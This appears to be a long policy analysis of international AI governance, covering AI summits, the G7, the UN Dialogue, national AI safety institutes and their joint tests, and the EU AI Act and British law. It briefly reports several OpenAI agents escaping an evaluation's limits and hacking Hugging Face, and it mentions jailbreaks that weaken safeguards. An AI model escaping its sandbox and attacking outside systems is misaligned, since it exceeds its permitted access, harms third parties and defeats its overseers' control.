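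The critics' best argument is that development already has many forums, including the UN's agencies, development banks and the yearly AI for Good summit in Geneva, but in 2023 the United States, China and the leading companies had no other regular meeting to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. The release of a dangerous model may harm people in every country, so one government's rules cannot fully protect its citizens.

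Judging by the texts, the critics are right that governments dropped the language of severe risk. But the supporters did not get much in return, as governments made no firm promises on access. The New Delhi declaration offers lower-income countries a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is "voluntary and non-binding", and pledges no money or computing power. Nolan's headline credits the summit with "a $200 billion boost", but that money does not come from the declaration.

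*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tracks of participation, so that a wider public summit does not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. It also recommends technical meetings, a more durable secretariat and less power for each host to set the agenda. Bengio is one of its 14 authors, and a frontier track would give his report a more attentive audience. But a smaller group on frontier AI could recreate the exclusion that India and others complained about. To avoid that, the group would have to include some countries that do not build frontier models but are affected by them.

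Switzerland will have to decide how much of this to adopt when it hosts the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss government has put the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN laboratory, in charge of shaping it. One of the summit's two priorities is the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, so the word "safe" has at least returned to the plans. However, "use" does not cover risks that arise while a company is still developing a model.

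### The Hiroshima process and the OECD's questionnaire

The summit series has no permanent staff, but the G7 and the OECD have officials who carry work over from one year to the next. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Leaders at the Seoul summit supported putting the code into practice.

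The OECD runs the reporting framework for this code. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. If an AISI assessment finds that a certain kind of safeguard is easy to break, officials can look up which companies say they rely on it, or propose a new question about it.

Companies describe their own practices in their answers, and the framework does not show whether a company that reports testing for biological risk tests well. Companies can also decline to take part. China and India belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so the process has least influence on Chinese developers, whose freely downloadable models are among the hardest to control after release.

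G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection* reports that members reaffirmed support for the Hiroshima process and the reporting framework as a way to coordinate risk assessment. They also backed clearer definitions of "open" AI models. The ministers' most detailed work was on protecting children online. According to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, they acknowledged that AI "can be misused for malicious purposes". This was much vaguer than what ministers from the same seven countries had agreed in Seoul two years earlier. Agence Europe also reports that American reservations weakened the passage on data centres and sustainability.

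### The G7 leaders and "trusted partners"

G7 leaders took up frontier AI more directly when they met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, because they had just learned how easily they could lose access to it. On 12 June the US government had restricted Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. Accounts of the order differ. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by techpartner.news, reports that President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the government told Anthropic to suspend two models, and that the company then shut them down worldwide without advance notice.

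In response, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use the restricted American models, mainly to strengthen their defences against hackers. Anthropic's Mythos was the obvious example of such a model, because it is good at finding software flaws and could help both attackers and defenders. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told the leaders at lunch that Europe's use of the best models was in both sides' interest.

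The "trusted partners" scheme did not get past discussion at Évian, and the phrase does not appear in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). Bitter describes the scheme only as a reported initiative, and reports that President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on access in the following weeks.

The leaders agreed on narrower and more practical steps. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" in light of the latest frontier models, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another more.

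The G7 can act on an assessment faster than a summit of 90 governments can. If testers find that a model can break into bank networks, finance ministers and central bankers can warn the banks, and cybersecurity agencies can share a fix, without waiting for a declaration. This makes the group best suited to findings about hacking. It is much less suited to findings about loss of control, because preventing that is not the job of any finance ministry or central bank.

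A government also needs access to a model to repeat another government's tests of it. If the United States decides which countries are trusted, it will also decide which countries can confirm or dispute official claims about American models. Britain's AISI already depends on the goodwill of companies for access, and events in June 2026 showed that it could depend on the White House's goodwill as well.

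At the Évian summit, the G7 leaders agreed to share evaluations of how AI models affect children's safety, not of frontier risk in general. Bitter writes that they unanimously agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models, which sounds like a major agreement on official testing. But the full sentence in the G7 text ends by stating the purpose, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety".

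The G7 summit at Évian included the companies that make the leading American models, but not China, whose government oversees their main competitors. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the leaders' working session, along with executives from companies in every G7 country and one from India. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the leaders' statement as partner countries.

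The episode offers some support for Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), which had suggested in March that rapid progress towards global governance of AI may become politically possible only in a crisis. Leaders did respond within days to the threat of losing access, but they focused on getting the models back and defending their own banks rather than on global governance.

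### The UN Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to every UN member state, and companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. Its scientific document was the preliminary report of the UN's own panel, published five days earlier. Unlike the participants in Paris and New Delhi, those in Geneva used the science they were given. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the meeting drew on the panel's findings about sexual deepfakes, environmental harm, the patchwork of governance schemes and AI agents that nobody can evaluate reliably.

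The main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Small groups of countries could work on a shared problem, such as detecting deepfakes or pooling computing power, and others could adopt the results. Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This would mean shared terms, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible systems for reporting incidents, and tests in several languages.

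Agreement on these technical matters would remove real obstacles. An official in one country can't easily use another's assessment if "systemic risk" means job losses in one and weapons in the other. If several countries recognised the same tests, a developer in a poorer country could show just once that its product was safe, instead of paying for a new certificate in each market. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree on these matters because doing so doesn't require them to accept a particular finding about danger.

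Chatham House compares the Dialogue's approach to those of the IPCC, the World Health Organization and the UN's aviation agency. The comparison is generous, because the Dialogue has no procedure like the IPCC's, where governments approve summaries line by line, or the aviation agency's, which sets technical standards that airlines and airports follow. Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with the US-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO, and expects it to be most useful to everyone else.

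The Dialogue is open to all states, but its remit, like the scientific panel's, excludes military uses of AI. It also cannot make a company hand over a model or answer a question. It can therefore spread assessments to governments that would otherwise never see them, but it cannot produce or verify them.

The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in 2027. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution, so a new Secretary-General cannot abolish it alone. Chatham House thinks neglect is the greater danger, and wants the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to lead the work. A simple test of that office's success would be whether governments have a common way of describing risks and reporting incidents by the end of 2027, as Costa Rica proposed.

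## Do governments copy one another's assessments and institutions?

In the two years after Britain founded AISI, eight other large economies and the EU set up or announced similar bodies. They may have copied Britain, but they may also have reacted separately to ChatGPT, which had shown every government at once how quickly AI was improving.

Political scientists call this copying "policy diffusion". *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, defines it as decisions "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Its null hypothesis, the explanation to keep until the evidence rules it out, is that each government decided on its own. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) compares this to people opening umbrellas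 when it starts to rain, who all do the same thing at the same time without copying one another.

### Four ways a policy can spread

A government learns when evidence from abroad changes its beliefs, especially about whether a policy works. To show learning on AI, a researcher would need to measure an institute's success, for example by counting the dangerous flaws it found that companies then fixed. The researcher would also have to show that other governments acted after successes and held back after failures. A government that founded its institute before any other institute had results cannot have learned from those results.

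Emulation is copying a policy because it has come to look like what a responsible government does, whether or not it works. Simmons and colleagues cite research on countries that ratified treaties on welfare rights without having the money to carry them out. The equivalent on AI would be a government that opens an institute with the usual name just before a summit but gives it no means of testing anything. An institute designed around a domestic problem, with its own name and methods, would suggest that the government had decided independently.

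Competition means matching a rival's policy for fear of losing investment or exports. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their closest competitors had signed. If competition shaped AI policy, a government would loosen its testing rules soon after the countries it competes with for data centres and AI companies had loosened theirs, and would take less notice of other countries. Competition between countries would not explain the change if the government was responding to complaints from its own companies, regardless of what its rivals did.

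In coercion, a powerful country changes the costs and benefits of a policy for a weaker one. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted this particular policy, and find the channel they used. The United States would be coercing an ally if it offered access to a restricted model only to countries that adopted American security rules, and the ally adopted rules it would otherwise have rejected. Maggetti and Gilardi don't count coercion as diffusion, because they think diffusion implies that no central actor coordinates the spread. They would treat such a case as ordinary power politics.

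Researchers often confuse these mechanisms. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles and found that different authors used the same indicator for different mechanisms. One common indicator is membership of the same organisation, which fits both learning and emulation because members exchange information and also pick up one another's norms. A count of earlier adopters has a similar weakness, since it does not show why the next country followed.

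### How the institutes compare

| Body and date | Parent body | Legal basis | Published staff or budget | Ran models in a joint test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, November 2023 | Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet of July 2026 | Government decision | £100 million at first, for the taskforce it grew from; over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | Yes |
| United States, November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Government decision | $10 million allocated in March 2024 | Yes |
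| Japan, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | About 23 people | Yes |
| Singapore, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | New name for a centre founded in 2022 | S$10 million a year | Yes |
| EU AI Office, May 2024 | European Commission | Powers under the EU's AI Act | Not available | Yes |
| Canada, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | None documented |
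| South Korea, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision | 10 to 20 billion won a year and at least 30 people, as planned | Yes |
| India, announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Ministerial announcement | Possibly ₹200 million to begin with | Took no part |
| France, January 2025 | National security secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision | Not available | Yes |
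| Australia, announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | A$29.9 million over four years | Yes, before the institute existed |

The last column understates what some institutes can do, because it covers only the joint tests described below and omits early access to unreleased models.

Governments copied the name most closely. Eight of the ten bodies were first called an "AI Safety Institute" or something very similar; the exceptions are the EU's AI Office and France's institute for AI evaluation and security. Most governments also followed Britain and the United States in creating the body by executive decision and attaching it to an existing ministry, agency or research centre. Some of the software spread too. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), in May 2024 the institute released its testing platform,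 Inspect, for anyone to use, and other institutes later ran joint tests with it.

Other governments did not copy Britain's budget. Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Australia published plans worth very roughly 5 to 15 million US dollars a year each, while Britain's taskforce started with £100 million. They also did not copy the later shift in emphasis away from safety. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute nine months after Britain had dropped "Safety" from its institute's name and five months after the United States had done the same. India's plans differed in content, with work through universities and other partners, Indian datasets and attention to the country's languages and cultures.

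The EU's AI Office differs most from the British model, because it can demand information from companies and fine them. Its powers come from a law that the EU was already negotiating before AISI existed, so Britain's example cannot explain them.

Learning from others' results is a poor explanation for the first wave of institutes. Japan opened its institute three months after Britain opened AISI, which had not yet published any technical results. AISI published its first post on its tests in May 2024, the same month that Singapore renamed its centre and South Korea announced its plans. All ten bodies in the table existed or had been announced before the *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared in December 2025. Australia is the most likely to have learned from other countries, since it had two years of their experience to draw on, but its published budget and remit do not show what, if anything,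 it learned.

The dates fit emulation better. South Korea announced its institute in the month it co-hosted a summit, and France created one ten days before the Paris summit. India announced its own just before the same summit, which its prime minister co-chaired. But Britain was plainly promoting the spread as well as setting an example, so Maggetti and Gilardi might hesitate to call this diffusion. Britain signed an agreement with the American institute in April 2024 and another with Canada in May, six months before Canada's institute opened, and AISI wrote that it wanted to build a network of such bodies.

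Separate reactions to the same news can explain why so many governments started to worry about AI at about the same time, but not easily why eight of them chose the same name. There is little evidence of competition. AISI opened an office in San Francisco partly to recruit there, and Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, but neither fact shows that another government founded an institute for fear of losing business. There is also no public sign of coercion.

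### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders agreed to connect their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. It now has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy took part in the Seoul agreement but are not members, and India has never been one.

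The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as a complement to existing documents, most notably one from NIST. The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers topics such as how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and how to get the best performance out of a model.

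Members have published three joint tests.

| Date | Led by | Models | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore and the United States | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Five types of harm in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts |
| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud) and Britain (hacking) | Anonymous, some open and some closed | About 1,500 agent tasks in nine languages, and 119 hacking tasks |

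The institutes wanted to know whether they would get the same results if they tested the same thing. None of the tests was meant to show how dangerous the best models were.

### What the joint tests revealed

In a pilot test, three national institutes gave the same Llama model the same school mathematics problems and at first got different scores. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American institute recorded 96.4% correct, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. Staff compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to the way their software picked out the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

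The reading test results were harder to reconcile because nobody had made a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions. The British and American teams each reported a margin of error of less than half a point, yet their scores were more than nine points apart. Such margins cover chance variation but not the tester's choices, which can matter far more. An official who sees two institutes disagree about a model should therefore ask how each prompted it before concluding that one is wrong.

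In the second exercise, the institutes studied whether they could rely on an AI model to grade answers. Native speakers checked its verdicts on whether each answer was acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the model under test had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning.

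Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The figures are only indicative, because the tests were run once per language and few people checked the answers.

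Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so. Better software would not fix this problem, because what counts as a harmful answer can depend on where the user lives. Two institutes may therefore reasonably give the same answer different marks.

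The third exercise tested agents. The safer model passed only about 57% of the data-leak and fraud tasks in its best language, while the best results in the earlier exercise on ordinary conversation reached about 99%. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* warns that the models and topics also differed, so the figures may overstate how much worse agents are. The two AI judges disagreed with humans on about 23% and 28% of cases and were mostly too lenient.

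Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the office ran models itself. The teams varied the instructions, the tools and the amount of text allowed, and found that most of these changes made little difference. The results depended far more on the choice of benchmark. In the baseline runs, one model solved about 67% of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark and about 10% of those in Cybench, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

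The exercise also shows how a finding can change between a report and its summary. The full report found that Model E did worse when testers raised its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, while Model F was unaffected. AISI's online summary reverses the two models. The error matters little here, but a foreign official who read only the summary would have been misinformed about which model was affected.

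### Who does the testing

Taking part in a joint test does not necessarily give an institute the ability to run one. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used published documents to work out what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The documents do not record Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

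Kenya's role did grow. In the second exercise its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But according to the reports, the leading institute ran those tasks, and it also supplied the scoring method. The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institution took part to check their Telugu and Hindi judgements.

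Adan and colleagues describe Kenya's position as "extractive collaboration", in which a country contributes labour and ideas but others keep control. That may be too harsh, because they acknowledge that the documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, since Canada is a rich country with C$50 million to spend. Either way, their recommendation that each member have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test seems right, because more members could then repeat a result they doubted.

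Australia's experience suggests that the network can help a government build its own institute. Australia ran models in the second and third exercises before it had an institute, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency. Australia announced its institute four months after the third exercise. This order of events is consistent with Australia having learned from the exercises, but also with it having followed a trend late.

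The network has so far been better at spreading methods than findings. Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025, and anyone could download most of the tested models whose identity is public. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used its version of Cybench. No published joint test has checked AISI's later claims about Mythos or GPT-5.5.

### A warning passed between allies

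Security agencies have faster channels. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* revealed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

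On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems "currently in use". The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported in The Record that Britain's NCSC had already heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid. He also clarified that it was separate from research Anthropic had published that week on a theoretical attack against the next generation of encryption.

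Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and deferred to the NSA on who had made the discovery. The Prime Minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment that the danger was serious but neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

The two governments then gave different advice. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, which calls for organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse did make the message firmer, insisting that the deadlines "aren't optional". He had some reason to be calm, since about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection.

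Learning, as Simmons and colleagues define it, fits this case best, because British officials received new evidence and became more confident in a policy they already had. The case isn't policy diffusion in the strict sense, however, because Britain learned a mathematical fact from the United States but did not adopt the American policy of speeding up. If this were emulation, Britain would have copied the NSA's advice, and it did not. Competition for investment played no obvious part.

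This case is better described as dependence than as coercion. Simmons and colleagues count the "monopolization of information or expertise" among the possible tools of coercion, and the United States controlled what Britain learned and, it seems, what Britain could say. But coercion also requires that the stronger country wanted a policy the weaker one would have refused, and nothing suggests this. Whitehouse vouched for the discovery without explaining whether British mathematicians had checked it themselves or had relied on the NSA, so other governments cannot tell whether the British assessment is independent of the American one.

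They also cannot tell who else received the warning. A country outside the American intelligence partnerships may have learned of the weakness from the news.

### Do governments respond to reports or to events?

Perhaps governments respond less to reports than to the release of a powerful model or a serious incident. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gives the "unrelenting progress of frontier AI models" as the reason for organisations to reconsider risk. The White House set up its task force after Anthropic released Mythos, and the G7 leaders discussed access to models days after losing it. No official report has prompted an equally clear reaction.

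Reports and model releases tend to come out together, which makes it hard to tell which one a government is responding to. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in the month the model appeared, so a minister who acted that month could have been responding to either. Test results also help officials find out that a release matters. Without them, officials would have to rely on the company's own claims.

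One way to separate the effect of an official assessment from that of a model's release is to look for cases where only one of them happened. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI. If governments reacted to it as strongly as they did to similar models that AISI had tested, official tests would seem to add little. The Trends Report, by contrast, was an assessment not tied to any one release. A researcher could look for laws, budgets or instructions to agencies in the following months that used its figures or categories.

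Another approach is to compare countries. Everyone hears about a major release on the same day, but governments receive test results and private briefings at different times and in different detail. If releases alone drive policy, members of the network should react no sooner than similar countries outside it. If they do react sooner, this information probably helped, though countries that joined may already have cared more.

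Secrecy limits both approaches. A researcher using only public documents would conclude that Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses on 2 December, when the NSA made its announcement, although the classified message may have reached London days or weeks earlier.

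## When does a risk assessment become a legal duty?

In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended company network. The finding created no legal duty for Anthropic in Britain, which has no law on frontier AI safety. In the EU, a similar finding could now lead to an order to make the model safer or take it off the market.

A law needs several parts before a finding can create a legal duty. It needs a threshold so that developers know which models it covers. It must require them to assess those models and report the results and any accidents. It also needs an authority that can check the reports, and a penalty for developers that don't cooperate, because without one they may not report at all.

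### The EU's threshold and duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, which several institutes used in their first joint test, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

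A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model crosses the threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users. It can change the threshold without a new law.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

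- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

The Act names no test that a model must pass. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers four named risks, including weapons and manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, define levels of risk they will not accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They also agree to file a first report of an incident within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death,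 and 15 for other serious harm.

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

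The Act's definition of a serious incident limits the reporting duty. It depends on results, such as a death or serious damage to property, and refers to AI systems, the finished products, rather than the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident that caused no physical damage and concludes that the definition alone would not require a report. The Commission has tried to address this with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents. LawAI thinks the guidelines carry weight because only the Commission enforces these rules. But a company could still contest the Commission's interpretation in court, because guidelines cannot change a law.

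### What the Commission can do, and has done

Developers had duties for the first year, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, and for confidential reports from whistleblowers. The rules cover developers outside the EU if they offer their models there.

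The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay €600 million.

A panel of independent scientists can also start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission must then look at the evidence, but officials decide what to do next, which may include demanding information or evaluating the model. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel has a comparable power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the EU panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped lead the China-convened group that classified frontier risks in 2026.

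The system's first big test came in July 2026, just before the powers took effect. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

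The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 developers. Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, and mainly concerned companies that had not joined voluntary talks or published a summary of their training data.

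On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was time for developers "to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also quotes him as saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. So far, the public record of enforcement contains questions and warnings but no fines or recalls.

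The Commission may also struggle to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit will probably have to rely heavily on outside experts, whom the Act allows it to appoint, and on the companies' own reports.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, left in place the duties on general-purpose models and the date on which the Commission could start to enforce them. According to 高, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

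### Britain's ten gaps

In Britain, AISI still tests models only with the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models' release, but warn that its access has been under threat.

The House of Commons committee that oversees the business department examined this arrangement in a report of 18 November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British framework:

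1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The state has no power to restrict or halt deployment.
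8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Britain therefore lacks a threshold, duties to assess and report, an authority that can require checks, and a penalty. The EU at least partly addresses most of the ten.

The committee argues that voluntary cooperation fails when a company does not share a model before release, does not disclose an incident, or disagrees with government testers about whether a model is safe. The third situation supports the argument most strongly, because better relations with the companies would not solve it. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and its developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it. The committee wants the government to make such decisions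 and answer to Parliament for them.

Its recommendations address all ten gaps. On the three most contested, the committee wants a legal route to model access, compulsory incident reporting and a power to restrict or stop deployment. It also suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The government has not yet agreed to a bill, and the committee asks ministers to explain how old and new laws would fit together.

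The title reflects the committee's main political argument, that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. This is a reasonable argument for rules in general, but it does not show that these particular rules would create trust, or that a lack of trust is what holds adoption back.

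Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for legislation, but for different reasons. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress. Its examples include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and employers' use of AI to flag workers for discipline. The committee objected that powerful developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

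Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations from the human rights committee, including due diligence duties on developers and a ban on AI that infers emotions. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee also wants an oversight body for the whole AI supply chain. Ministers who say they are considering "an AI bill" could mean either of two quite different bills. A bill built on the committee's proposals would deal mainly with what AI does to people now, while one built on *Guardrails for growth* would deal mainly with what the next models might do.

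### What ministers have answered

The government normally has two months to answer a committee, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by mid-January 2027. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has already replied informally, telling the BBC on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that companies build most frontier models in the United States and China, and that a British law could leave Britain without access to them. He said effective legislation was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*).

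This is hard to reconcile with what the Prime Minister had told a parliamentary committee six days earlier. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham listed rapid incident reporting and independent verification among his principles. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, said these principles echoed that report. Burnham and Reynolds could both be right if the government wants these measures in an international agreement first. British legislation would then depend on negotiations that have barely begun.

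The government has also not ruled out legal powers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on AI-enabled cyber risks, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes the amendment, describes it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refuse. The amendment could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre relied on the developer's model.

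If Smith reads the amendment correctly, a cybersecurity bill could introduce compulsory testing in Britain, even though a minister has rejected the idea on television. The power would be narrower than the committee wants. Because it would be based on the security of essential services, it would apply more easily to a model that can hack than to one that can help make a weapon.

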